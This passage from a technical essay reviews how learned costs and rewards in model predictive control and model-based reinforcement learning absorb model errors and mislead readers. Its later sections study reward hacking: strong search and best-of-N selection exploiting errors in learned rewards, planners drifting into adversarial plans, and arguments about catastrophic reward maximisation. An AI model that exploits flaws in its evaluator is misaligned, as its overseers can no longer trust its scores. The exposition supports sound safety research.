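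With a planning depth of zero, the scores are the rewards, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy gradient method, a standard way to train a controller that doesn't plan. Theorem 3 in the same paper shows that deeper planning does not restrict what training can produce, provided that the reward can take any value for each combination of observation and action. This holds even though the agent then has to act sensibly according to its model.

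The proof starts with any table of scores C(o, a) for taking action a after observation o. It then defines the reward as follows:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · (average of the best score C over predicted next observations)

A planner with an unlimited horizon scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted best score at the next step. With this reward, the addition cancels the subtraction, so the planner's scores are exactly C. C can be any table of scores, so for any model and any behaviour that such a table can produce, some reward makes the planner behave that way. If C is the true Q*, the formula is the same as Gros and Zanon's, with rewards in place of costs.

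In an extreme case, the simple cart's planner has a stage cost of (u − x/2)² and no terminal cost. At every step it pushes the cart away from the mark by half the cart's current distance, because that push makes the step's cost zero wherever the cart is. It does this at every horizon and with every model, including one in which pushes have no effect. The planner still searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost, but its predictions don't affect what it does.

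Hard constraints and the form of the cost therefore limit a machine's behaviour, but planning itself does not. For example, if the model is x + u and the cost has only positive weights on x² and u², no choice of weights makes the cart move away from the mark. A large neural network used as a cost comes much closer to the free table in the theorem.

Sorg and colleagues tested the theorem by giving the bird a fixed model in which the corridors had no walls between them. With a reward table whose entries could be set freely, birds that planned 0, 2 and 6 steps ahead all eventually ate worms at the best possible rate, but the wrong model slowed learning by a factor of more than 10. The bird that planned 0 steps ahead, and so ignored the model, learned fastest. Deeper planning slowed learning, presumably because the reward had more bad predictions to cancel. With a simpler, less flexible reward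 based on recency, birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached the best rate, even when they could learn a correct model.

A learned reward can also make up for faults in the learning algorithm. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) extends the optimal reward idea to agents that learn without planning. Many policy gradient methods leave out a discount that the exact calculation needs, which biases what they learn. Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough reward, together with an adjusted discount factor, can reproduce the exact update. That reward would partly reflect the discount missing from the training code.

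### Stage cost or terminal cost

In Gros and Zanon's theorem, a short horizon affects only the terminal cost. Sorg and colleagues similarly conclude that a trained stage reward cannot beat the right terminal value if a planner searches every branch and its horizon is its only limit.

Many planners sample a few branches instead of searching them all, which can introduce errors at any step of the plan. Sorg and colleagues tested this in 5×5 mazes with eight pits, where a fifth of the moves went sideways. One planner considered only two sampled outcomes for each action, so it could underrate a good route if a sample included a fall into a pit, or overrate a risky route if none did. Trained stage rewards did better than trained terminal values at every depth and came close to optimal performance. Even with the exact optimal value function, V*, as its terminal value, the planner did better looking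 one step ahead than three, because a deeper search contains more sampling errors.

They found the same advantage for stage rewards with UCT, a widely used planner that averages over many sampled runs. UCT's early runs include poor moves, which lower the average score of good routes. In both cases, a trained reward for stepping next to a pit would depend on how the planner samples as well as on how bad it is to fall in. Gros and Zanon's theorem doesn't cover these errors because it assumes the planner finds the exact minimum.

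Designers can also leave out the terminal cost, and then the stage cost has to make up for the short horizon. Rickenbach, Lahoud and colleagues (2025), in *ZipMPC*, trained racing planners of this kind. They used the same kind of imitation as for the camera-guided racer, but their neural network sets the cost from the car's state and the curvature of the track ahead. In simulation, a five-step planner took 9.10 seconds per lap with hand-tuned weights and 8.39 seconds with the learned cost. A 25-step planner took 8.29 seconds.

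One of the learned cost terms is proportional to the car's sideways position. Its weight is positive in right-hand bends and negative in left-hand ones, so the side of the track it favours depends on the direction of the bend. The designers don't prefer either side. When the plan is too short to reach a bend, the term moves the car to where a longer plan would have put it.

The learned cost worked almost as well on two tracks the network had not seen in training, with laps within 0.04 seconds of the 25-step planner's. As with the bird, this shows that the correction suits the planner's limit. If engineers later gave the car a 25-step horizon and kept the learned terms, the planner would probably allow for each bend twice. With a more realistic tyre model, the learned cost made up for only part of the short horizon's effect. It cut a 12-step planner's lap from 20.4 to 12.8 seconds, but a 45-step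 planner needed only 9.9.

### Trained weights in recent controllers

The tuning studies in *To Learn or Not to Learn* allow a direct comparison, because the evaluation cost and the planner's cost both consist of weights on squared terms. The experimenters tuned an MPC to balance a pole on a moving cart, and scored each setting with a fixed evaluation cost. The weights were:

| Weight on | Evaluation cost | Tuned planner |
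|---|---|---|
| First state variable | 20 | 52.57 |
| Second state variable | 40 | 105.97 |
| Third state variable | 200 | 200 |
| Fourth state variable | 5 | 3.32 |
| Control effort | 0.01 | 0.0861 |

The tuned planner also has a small penalty on abrupt control changes, which the evaluation cost lacks. For a simulated quadrotor, tuning raised the weight on each rotor's effort from 0.01 to 0.833. An engineer who read the tuned weights would overestimate how much the designers cared about effort by a factor of 83. Some of these differences may have little effect on behaviour.

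Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, offer an explanation for each change in their weights. They simulated a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and recorded the cost it accumulated over long walks. They then adjusted the planner's cost and six gains in its model until the planner's forecasts for the recorded actions matched the measured totals.

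The terminal weights rose sharply, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the costs the short horizon leaves out. The weights on joint torque also rose, and the weights on keeping the swinging foot to its reference path fell slightly. They explain that looser foot tracking gives the planner more freedom to keep the robot balanced. If they are right, the lower weight doesn't mean the designers care less about where the foot goes.

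Performance improved modestly. Over six trials in which the experimenters pushed the robot, tracking error fell by 1.3% and near-peak control effort by 5.3%. Settling time fell from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.010 seconds. Training changed the model's gains and the cost weights together, so these results cannot show which weights make up for the horizon and which for the model.

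Other recent work relies directly on Gros and Zanon's approach. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses Q-learning to fit a planner's initial, stage and terminal costs to the true action values. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* describes adjusting the cost as an alternative to learning a better model, and calls the approach more interpretable than reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. But when the cost is adjusted to compensate for the model's errors, a reader needs to know those errors to tell from the weights what the designers want.

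The paper also warns that real planners often have too few adjustable parameters to reach the best policy. Even with few parameters, the model's errors can affect the learned cost. In the first example, the cart's cost had only one weight, and training still moved that weight to 4/3.

Mallick and colleagues, who cite the same theorem, make the correction easier to see by keeping their learned terms separate from the economic cost. For the cart, the designers' weight would stay at 1 and a separate term would hold the extra 1/3. An engineer who corrected the motor's strength could then delete that term and recover the best push.

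## When other learned parts share the work of the cost

An engineer who knows how a planner's model is wrong can often work out what a fixed set of trained weights is compensating for. This is harder when the weights or the model depend on another trained part. In some controllers, a neural network sets a new cost at every step from the latest sensor readings. In others, training adjusts the planner's model along with its cost.

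### A new cost at every step

Actor-critic MPC, Romero and colleagues' drone-racing controller, has three main parts. A neural network called the cost map takes in the drone's velocity, its orientation, and the relative positions of the next two gates, and outputs the planner's cost weights. The planner uses a model of the drone's physics to choose the thrust and rotation rates. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the future reward from the current state.

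Training takes place in simulation. The program adds random noise to the planner's actions and makes an action more likely if its result is better than the critic estimated. It does this by passing a gradient back through the planner into the cost map. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating. Passing a gate adds 10 points, finishing adds 10, and a collision subtracts 10.

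None of those terms appears in the planner's cost, which has only a quadratic and a linear weight for each state variable and control at each planned step. The racing planner plans just two steps ahead. If those steps are as long as the drone's 20-millisecond control steps, a plan covers less than a metre of flight at top speed. The cost map therefore has to turn a task like flying through the next gate into weights for the next few hundredths of a second.

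The real drone reached 21 metres per second. Its laps took 5.40 seconds on average, against 5.39 for an ordinary neural network trained on the same reward, so planning did not make it faster. It also made training much slower, at 11.5 hours instead of 21 minutes. The advantage appeared in simulated tests under conditions that the controllers had not met in training. The success rates were:

| Controller | Horizontal track | Vertical track | Vertical track with wind |
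|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 74.8% | 53.6% | 6.5% |
| MPC following a precomputed path | 64.9% | 72.3% | 0% |
| Actor-critic MPC | 90.4% | 64.5% | 83.3% |

In the tests without wind, the drones started from anywhere in a 3-metre cube, although the two learned controllers had trained in a 1-metre cube. When there was wind, it pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight over two metres of its descent. The path-following planner did best on the vertical track without wind, but flew at less than half the speed of the others.

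Romero and colleagues also made the drone up to 27% heavier and changed its resistance to turning by up to 80% and its rotation limits by up to 40%. Actor-critic MPC completed more runs than the ordinary network across these changes, and the researchers attribute this to the planner's model. They do not say whether they gave that model the new values. If they did, the results are some evidence that the cost meets the replanning condition; otherwise, the results show only that the controller tolerates a wrong model. The cost map also responds to every new velocity and orientation, so some of the robustness may come from the network.

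### Passing an action through the cost

A cost map can make the planner irrelevant. Suppose a network computes an action v and outputs a cost on the control u with no weight on the state, a weight of 1 on u², and a linear term of −2vu. The planner then minimises u² − 2vu, which equals (u − v)² − v², so it outputs v with any model and any horizon, as long as v is within the control limits. The whole system therefore behaves like an ordinary neural network.

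The theorem about free reward tables in the last section implied that a planner can produce any behaviour, but only with a very flexible reward. Here a simple quadratic is enough, because the network can change v with every observation.

Romero and colleagues allow no cost terms that multiply one variable by another, and they keep every weight, quadratic or linear, between 0.1 and 100,000. The first restriction rules out a term like 6xu, which appeared in the shaped cart costs. But a network that receives the cart's current position can still produce the same effect on the first planned step by using a linear term. When the cart is at 10, for example, 6xu equals 60u.

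The bounds restrict the cost more, because they make every linear weight positive. With the cart at 10, a one-step planner with weights of 0.1 on x₁² and x₁, 1,000 on u² and 6,000 on u pushes by −3.001, very close to the −3 that the control terms alone would give. The network can produce practically any other push to the left in the same way. But no allowed weights produce a push to the right, because with the cart at 10 such a push increases every term in the cost. With the cart at −10, the network can produce any push to the left, or a push of less than 10 to the right.

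For the drone, the effect of the bounds depends on where the planner's coordinates have their zeros and which directions are positive, but the bounds clearly leave a lot of room for the planner to pass actions through. The wind test suggests that training did not produce a planner that only does this, since such a planner should have done about as well as the ordinary network. This evidence is indirect, because networks trained in different ways can also differ for other reasons.

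With a longer horizon, the planner does more, but the network also has to set more weights. In their faster version, which kept the same bounds, Buo and colleagues recorded simulated laps of 5.10 seconds with a two-step horizon and 4.98 with a five-step one. With ten steps, the planner had 140 variables and training did not converge. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, saying that a simple network struggles to produce costs that are consistent from one planned step to the next. They suggest holding the cost constant over several steps, which would also leave fewer weights to interpret.

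### Task or expected return

Romero and colleagues tested whether the learned cost is related to the critic's estimate of future reward. There is good reason to expect this, because the ideal terminal cost is the negative of the value function V, which here measures reward. The weights on the last step should therefore reflect the shape of V near the end of the plan.

To make this precise, let τ stand for the last planned state and control together, and let f be the model that predicts the state after them. Near a given point, the value of that state is approximately

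V(f(τ)) ≈ constant + Δτ + τᵀHτ.

Here Δ describes the slope of V, and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature. If a linear approximation of the model multiplies the state by A and the control by B, then Δ is the critic's slope times [A, B], and H is [A, B]ᵀ times the critic's curvature times [A, B]. The planner's last step has quadratic weights Q and linear weights p, so Q should correspond to H and p to Δ.

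The experimenters trained a drone to hover at a fixed point, with a quadratic penalty as its reward and a two-step horizon. They collected 524,288 samples of Q, p, H and Δ, and fitted a linear probe, a single layer that computes weighted sums of its inputs. The probe predicted Q from H and p from Δ with high accuracy. It failed completely on random data, so it had not just memorised the samples. When plotted against two components of velocity, the learned cost also looked like the value function upside down, but on a different scale.

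Romero and colleagues conclude that the value function and the learned cost are strongly related. The probe's result is reasonable evidence that the cost contains information about expected return, but it does not show that the cost and the value function are the same. For the cart, V is −1.618x² and the next position is x + u, so the matching cost would be 1.618(x + u)². This contains a term in xu, which the drone's cost cannot have. The probe can find a relationship despite this mismatch because it can combine the entries of H in any proportions.

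The probe might also succeed simply because the learned weights, the critic's curvature, A and B all vary with the drone's state. Quantities that depend on the same state can predict one another without having the same meaning. Comparing against random data cannot rule this out. Fitting the probe to the slope and curvature of an untrained critic at the same states would be a better comparison. In an exact LQR problem, H would be the same in every state, leaving no variation to predict, so the probe's success depends on how the drone differs from that case.

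Hovering is also a poor task for telling a goal from expected return. The penalty for being away from the hover point and the total future penalty are both lowest at that point and rise in every direction. For the cart, they are x² and 1.618x², which differ only in scale. Racing would separate them better because its reward depends on progress and its value function depends on the gates ahead, but the probe covered only hovering.

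In a race, the planner's cost has no terms for gates, progress or collisions, so it can hardly be a description of the task. Plots by Romero and colleagues show the region of highest value jumping to the next gate as soon as the drone passes one. The researchers interpret this as a switch between modes that the cost map makes possible. The cost's weights at any moment are therefore better read as directions for the next moment of flight than as a description of the task. If the weights do follow expected return, they also depend on the drone and track that the critic learned about.

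### Learned additions to a hand-written cost

Some designers keep a hand-written cost and train a network to add to it. *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a wheeled indoor robot. The hand-written part penalises speed, turning, coming too close to obstacles, and being far from the goal or facing the wrong way. A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, is trained on demonstrations to take a map of the occupied space around the robot and add quadratic and linear terms to the cost.

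In a simulated test, the goal was on the other side of a wall with a doorway. The hand-written cost drew the robot to the point on the wall nearest the goal, where it got stuck, and it got through the doorway in only 24 of 100 trials. With the learned terms added, it succeeded in 86. These terms supply a route that the planner can't find when it plans only 20 steps ahead; they don't express a preference for doorways on the designers' part.

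In another test, people drove the robot around a blind corner, keeping away from the inside in case someone was coming. With the learned terms, the robot also took the corner wide, and pedestrians and observers rated it higher than when it used only the hand-written cost. Here the learned terms captured something the designers wanted but had not managed to write down. In both tests, though, the terms have the same form and draw the robot away from the direct path, so a reader would need to know about the demonstrations to tell whether the terms encode a route or a preference.

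The added terms can also depend on irrelevant features. In a task where the robot had to go around a person blocking its way, Xiao and colleagues found that the network tended to memorise the walls, chairs and tables of the training building and sometimes did not respond properly to the person. They reduced the problem by randomly adding and removing background obstacles in the training maps.

A learned term can outweigh the hand-written terms and change the planner's behaviour, even when the hand-written terms stay in the program. Starting from 10, the one-step cart planner with the hand-written cost x₁² + u² pushes by −5. If a network adds 100u² − 600u to that cost, the planner pushes by +2.84, away from the mark. This addition meets Xiao and colleagues' requirement that the added quadratic part be convex (never curving downwards), and they put no such condition on the linear part.

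In their robot, the first planner uses the learned cost to make a plan. A second planner, which has only the hand-written cost, uses an intermediate state from that plan as its goal, so the learned cost also does not choose the final action. An engineer who inspected only the second planner would see a familiar cost with a goal that keeps changing.

Trisovic and colleagues use a similar design for their camera-guided racing car. They set the initial cost weights by hand, and a network outputs corrections to them. As in ZipMPC, one correction is a linear term on the car's sideways position d. Here the term also guides the car around obstacles. With a weight of 1 on d², adding −0.4d moves the lowest-cost position from the centre line to 0.2 metres to one side.

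These corrections depend on earlier camera images as well as the current one, because the network keeps a memory from frame to frame. On 100 difficult obstacle courses, the car completed 94% of laps with this memory and 46% without it. The same image can therefore lead to different costs, depending on whether an obstacle has just gone out of view. An engineer who recorded only the image and the weights might be unable to explain the difference.

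Obstacles also narrow the corridor in which the planner looks for a path, so avoiding them does not depend on the learned cost alone. In a separate test on 100 random courses, the car completed 99 and stopped safely on the other. A larger network that imitated the same expert without a planner crashed in 89 of 100 runs. The planner's structure clearly helps keep the car safe, but this comparison provides little evidence about whether its weights represent a goal.

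*AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits the network's role much further. The robot moves through narrow passages between moving obstacles. The network outputs three numbers, each between −0.5 and 0.5, which adjust the state weights, the control weights, and the position of the path the robot follows. Separate constraints keep the corners of the robot's body on one side of a line and each obstacle on the other.

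In 20 simulated trials, this planner always reached the goal without a collision. When the experimenters replaced the constraints with a penalty for collisions, all 20 trials failed. This suggests that the planner relied heavily on the constraints, although a different penalty might have worked. The planner can exceed the constraints by a limited amount, which adds to the plan's cost. Without that allowance, it could not find a solution in 14 of the 20 trials.

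The robot reached the goal in 35% of trials with a fixed cost, and in all of them when the three numbers were learned. Engineers can still check how three bounded numbers affect the robot by trying combinations across their range, which is impractical for the dozens of weights in the drone's cost. They can also read the rule against collisions separately from the adjustments that help the robot get through a gap.

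### Cost maps for driving

Self-driving systems often use a network to produce a cost map, which gives a cost to each patch of ground near the car. The planner adds up the costs along each candidate path and picks the path with the lowest total. The map is easy to display, and a high-cost area around a pedestrian seems to show clearly what the car should avoid. How far an engineer can trust that interpretation depends on how the network learned to produce the map.

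In *Aggressive Deep Driving*, Drews and colleagues (2017) trained a network to turn images from a small car's camera into a cost map of the track ahead. The training targets came from a surveyed map of the track, so each patch had a known correct cost. Engineers can check the network's output against these targets patch by patch, as they would any other prediction.

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng et al., 2019) describes a network that gives each patch of ground a cost for each moment in the near future. Zeng and colleagues had no correct costs for the network to copy, so they trained it to give a human driver's path a lower cost than other sampled paths. The required gap was larger for paths that were further from the human's or broke traffic rules. The network also learned to detect other road users and forecast their movements, so engineers can check those outputs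 as well as the costs.

Comparisons between whole paths don't fully determine the costs of individual patches. Suppose every candidate path spends one step in the first row of patches ahead and the next step in the second row. Adding 5 to every patch in the first row and subtracting 5 from every patch in the second leaves each path's total unchanged, but makes the first row look more dangerous. The training also stops pushing up a bad path's cost once it is far enough above the cost of the human's path. The map may therefore show that hitting a kerb and hitting a pedestrian are both worse than the human's path, without showing how much worse one is than the other.

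### Training the model along with the cost

Training both the model and the cost allows an error in one to hide an error in the other. In the last section, a weight of 4/3 on distance made up for a model with half the motor's true strength. Now let training adjust both the weight w and the model's motor strength b, whose true value is 1. A one-step planner with the model x + b·u and the cost w·x₁² + u² perfectly copies an expert who pushes by half the distance whenever

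w = 1/(2b − b²).

We can't distinguish these pairs of b and w from the expert's pushes alone. If we also recorded where the cart goes after each push, we could work out b, and then w.

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, the 2018 paper that introduced the efficient gradient method, includes some early experiments on this problem. The two most informative gave the learner the expert's cost and trained only the model. In one, the expert and the learner were LQR planners with three state variables, three controls, a five-step horizon and limits on the controls. The learner's model started from random values, and training compared only the two planners' outputs.

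In four of eight trials, the learner found the true model and copied the expert perfectly. In the other four, training got stuck, the model ended up far from the true one, and the copy was imperfect. The engineers could therefore have noticed the failure without knowing the true model. This differs from the cart example, where a wrong model and a wrong cost together give a perfect copy.

The other experiment used a pendulum with friction and a wind-like force, neither of which the learner's model could represent. Amos and colleagues found that fitting the model to the pendulum's recorded movements gave slightly better predictions of the next state, but fitting it to the expert's actions through the planner gave better imitation. When no available model is right, the one that leads to the best actions may not be the one that predicts best. Amos and colleagues argue that this is an advantage,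 because engineers usually want a model in order to do a task.

When training also changes other parts of the planner, the cost can become a misleading guide to the planner's behavior, even if the cost is hand-written and fixed. Suppose the designers set the cart's cost to x₁² + u², but the expert cares only two-thirds as much about distance and so pushes by 0.4 times the distance. If training can change only the model, it can match the expert perfectly by setting b to either 0.5 or 2, both of which are wrong by a factor of two. The cost still gives distance and effort equal weight, but the planner acts as if distance had two-thirds the weight of effort. If an engineer then corrects the model, the planner pushes by half the distance and no longer matches the expert.

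Amos and colleagues also trained the cost and the model together, on the pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole. The cost was a weighted distance from a goal state. Adjusting the weights and the goal at the same time made training unstable, so they alternated between the two. The expert's cost and model had the same form as the learner's, and Amos and colleagues report recovering the expert's true cost and dynamics in many cases.

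Even then, some parameters may have no unique value. The pendulum's model had adjustable values for mass, length and gravity. Doubling gravity and length and cutting the mass to a quarter leaves the pendulum's motion the same, whatever torque the controller applies. This ambiguity is harmless if engineers care only about how the pendulum moves, but it would matter if they used the learned mass to choose a stronger motor.

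### Models that predict only value

A planner can use a model that is wrong about some things, as long as the model gives plans the right scores. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every policy and function in those sets, they give the same sum of the expected reward for a step and the discounted expected value of the next state.

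Larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer equivalent models. If the sets include every policy and every function, only models that match the true environment remain. With small sets, a model can be very wrong about the environment and still be equivalent to it.

For the cart, suppose the only functions in the set are multiples of x². A model that predicts −(x + u) instead of x + u is then value equivalent to the true model, because it gets the cart's distance from the mark right, even though it puts the cart on the wrong side. With the designers' cost, a two-step planner using this model still makes the correct push of −6 when the cart is at 10. The cart moves to 4, although the planner predicted −4.

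The problem appears when someone edits the cost. If the designers want the cart to stop 2 to the right of the mark, they can change the stage cost to (x₁ − 2)² + u². A one-step planner then brings the cart to rest at 2 with the true model, but at −2 with the mirrored model. The new cost matches the designers' goal exactly, but it fails the editing condition because the mirrored model swaps left and right.

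Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses a model of this kind. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Other networks predict the next hidden state, the reward, the value and the likely actions, and a hand-written tree search uses these predictions to choose a move. Training requires the predicted rewards, values and actions to match their targets, but the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Because the reward function takes the hidden state as its input, an engineer cannot interpret the reward function without first finding out what the hidden states represent.

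*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts the value of action sequences that MuZero is unlikely to choose. Starting from states in MuZero's own play, it compared the prediction error for each sequence with how likely MuZero was to follow it. Errors were smaller for more likely sequences, across environments and at different stages of training. The model was therefore most reliable for the behaviour that had produced its training data.

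That is enough for a search that stays close to what MuZero already does, but it is a weaker basis for judging a very different plan or predicting what would happen after someone changed the reward. When an unusual plan gets a high score, we can't tell from the score alone whether the plan is good or the model is wrong about where it leads.

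## What hard search does to errors in a learned cost

The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose estimated cost is low only because the learned cost or the model is wrong about it. This can happen even when the data identify the true cost. Unlike the ambiguous costs in earlier sections, which fitted the observed behaviour perfectly, the learned cost here can be nearly right on the training data but badly wrong on the few plans a strong search selects.

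### Picking the lowest of many predictions

Suppose the true costs of a machine's possible plans average 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The learned cost adds an error to each one, and these errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4. Costs and errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve. The planner draws some plans at random and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The average results are:

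| Plans compared | Predicted cost of the chosen plan | Its true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| 100 | 87.5 | 95.5 |
| 1,000 | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| 10,000 | 80.7 | 93.1 |

Error makes up 64% of the chosen plan's apparent advantage over an average plan, however many plans the planner compares. Comparing more plans increases the apparent advantage, and therefore the error, but only slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the standard result that the best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations from the mean.

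In this example, a longer search still finds better plans, although their true costs are higher than predicted. But rare, large errors can make a longer search choose worse plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a predicted cost of 50 and a true cost of 200, and the planner picks such a plan whenever it finds one. The average true cost is then 98.3 if the planner compares 10 plans, 105.4 if it compares 100, and 161.1 if it compares 1,000. The average is lowest when the planner compares about ten plans.

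An engineer could easily miss this flaw. Nine times out of ten, a test of the learned cost on 100 random plans would include no badly misjudged plan. Over all plans, the flaw raises the root-mean-square error only from 4 to 6.2.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on what any method can achieve with an imperfect learned reward. They study best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N answers to a question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The mathematics also applies to a planner that samples N plans and carries out the one with the lowest learned cost.

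Their result relates three quantities:

- The error ε² is the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards, over answers that the language model normally gives.
- The regret is how far the chosen answer's true reward falls short of what some better policy would earn.
- The coverage coefficient C measures how rare the better policy's answers are. If that policy always gives an answer that the language model gives once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000.

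Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on worst-case regret that holds for any method of choosing an answer. For every C from 16 up to the largest possible value, some combination of a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a better policy with a coefficient of at most C gives the method a regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²).

For example, suppose a reward model scores every answer at 0.5. This is correct for all but one answer in 10,000, which is worth either 0 or 1. The average squared error is only 0.000025, because the misjudged answer is rare. Yet a method that picks this answer loses 0.5 if it is worth 0, and a method that avoids it loses 0.5 if it is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.25 on average either way. More computing can't help, because the scores are the same in both cases.

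The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a threshold. They saw this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the share of correct answers rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores stayed high. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on best-of-N's regret. The limit grows with the reward model's largest error, which can be large even when the average error is small.

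### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers must convey about their preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise a fixed reward. The reward scores only outcomes, and the designers set it before the agent learns which outcomes it can bring about.

An agent that acts without any information is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to suit that reward, which is usually much worse. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two agents.

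In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction s of outcomes are safe, and the agent can bring about any given outcome with probability p. It picks the attainable outcome with the highest reward. For this outcome to be safe with probability V, where V is greater than s, the reward must carry at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

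If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and V is one half, the bracket is about 4 bits. If the chance p that the agent can bring about any given outcome is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits. Each choice a person makes between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion choices. The total includes the factor 1/p because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to rank a great many of them correctly.

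The proof unrealistically assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend it to known groups of outcomes, where all outcomes within a group have the same value. The probability p is then the probability of reaching a group. They argue that p stays tiny, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

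That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Designers might recognise a broad group of futures that an agent can almost always reach, such as those in which a power grid keeps running as it does now. For that group p is close to 1, and the bound falls to a few bits. The theorem also concerns an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy in it. A planner that steers a drone by looking two steps ahead is very different from such an agent.

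### Planners that search too long

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as a planner keeps searching. Their planners use a neural network model to predict how a scene will change, and the cost is the distance, in the model's features, between the predicted scene and a goal image. Many of the errors come from the model, but a planner that ranks plans by predicted cost cannot distinguish them from errors in the cost.

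The main planner uses the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples 300 more from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this for 30 iterations. After each iteration, the experimenters carried out the current plan in a simulator to see whether it reached the goal.

In a task called Wall, the planner has to get from one room to another through a door. Its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling as the plans got worse. The model predicted that one final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator it ended on the wrong side of the wall.

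Of the 122 problems that at least one iteration solved, the final plan failed on 64, or 52%. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, since nobody could know in advance when to stop on each problem. The drop from 56% to 39% is a fairer measure.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and two of those six had no such failures. Hard search therefore doesn't always find damaging errors, even with a learned model.

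The planner's predictions give little warning that a plan will fail. The experimenters took problems that the planner had solved at some point and compared later plans that failed with those that succeeded. If the predicted cost were a good guide, failed plans would usually have the higher cost. On Wall, a failed plan had the higher cost only about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Scores that measure how unfamiliar a predicted scene is did little better.

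These tests ran each plan to the end. MPC replans along the way and could correct some mistakes, but that doesn't remove the problem. In Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a block, the planner solved 70% of problems with replanning, and 81% when the experimenters added a check on its predictions.

Gradient-based planners have the same problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that they often propose action sequences unlike any in the training data, and that small prediction errors accumulate as the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes a planner that ignores the gradient with respect to the model's input states. This stops the optimiser from exploiting states where a tiny change produces a large change in the prediction.

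### Giving a learned reward to a new agent

Engineers can also expose errors by training a new agent on a finished reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) first trained a reward on comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. An agent called the sampler produced the behaviour while learning to maximise the reward, and a program compared the pieces using a known true reward. The researchers then froze the learned reward, trained a new agent from scratch on it, and scored that agent by the true reward.

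One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose task is to move fast with little effort. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained, up to 8 million steps, but always used 2,000 comparisons. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. The new agents performed worse as sampler training got longer, even though the samplers themselves improved.

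McKinney and colleagues suggest that the long-trained samplers produced mostly good running, so the reward was trained on little data about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. The new agents used the same learning algorithm as the samplers, so this result reflects a different starting point rather than harder search. Training the sampler longer did not have the same effect in a simple 10×10 grid.

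Another experiment is closer to planning, because the researchers directly calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward. The agent moves on a 20×20 grid with two rooms and should stay in one of them. The samplers seldom entered the other room, so the learned reward was largely unconstrained there and was sometimes high by chance. Across 20 repeats, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to zero.

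A changed environment can have a similar effect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward trained on an expert's moves in a small grid. The learned reward closely matched the true reward on moves like these, but in another grid it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, leaving the agent with a true reward of zero.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from using feedback to correct a faulty reward. New agents trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. A repaired reward that works for a new agent can therefore still fail under longer optimisation.

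### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues against building any agent whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. In a planner with a learned cost, the cost and the model together are the evaluator.

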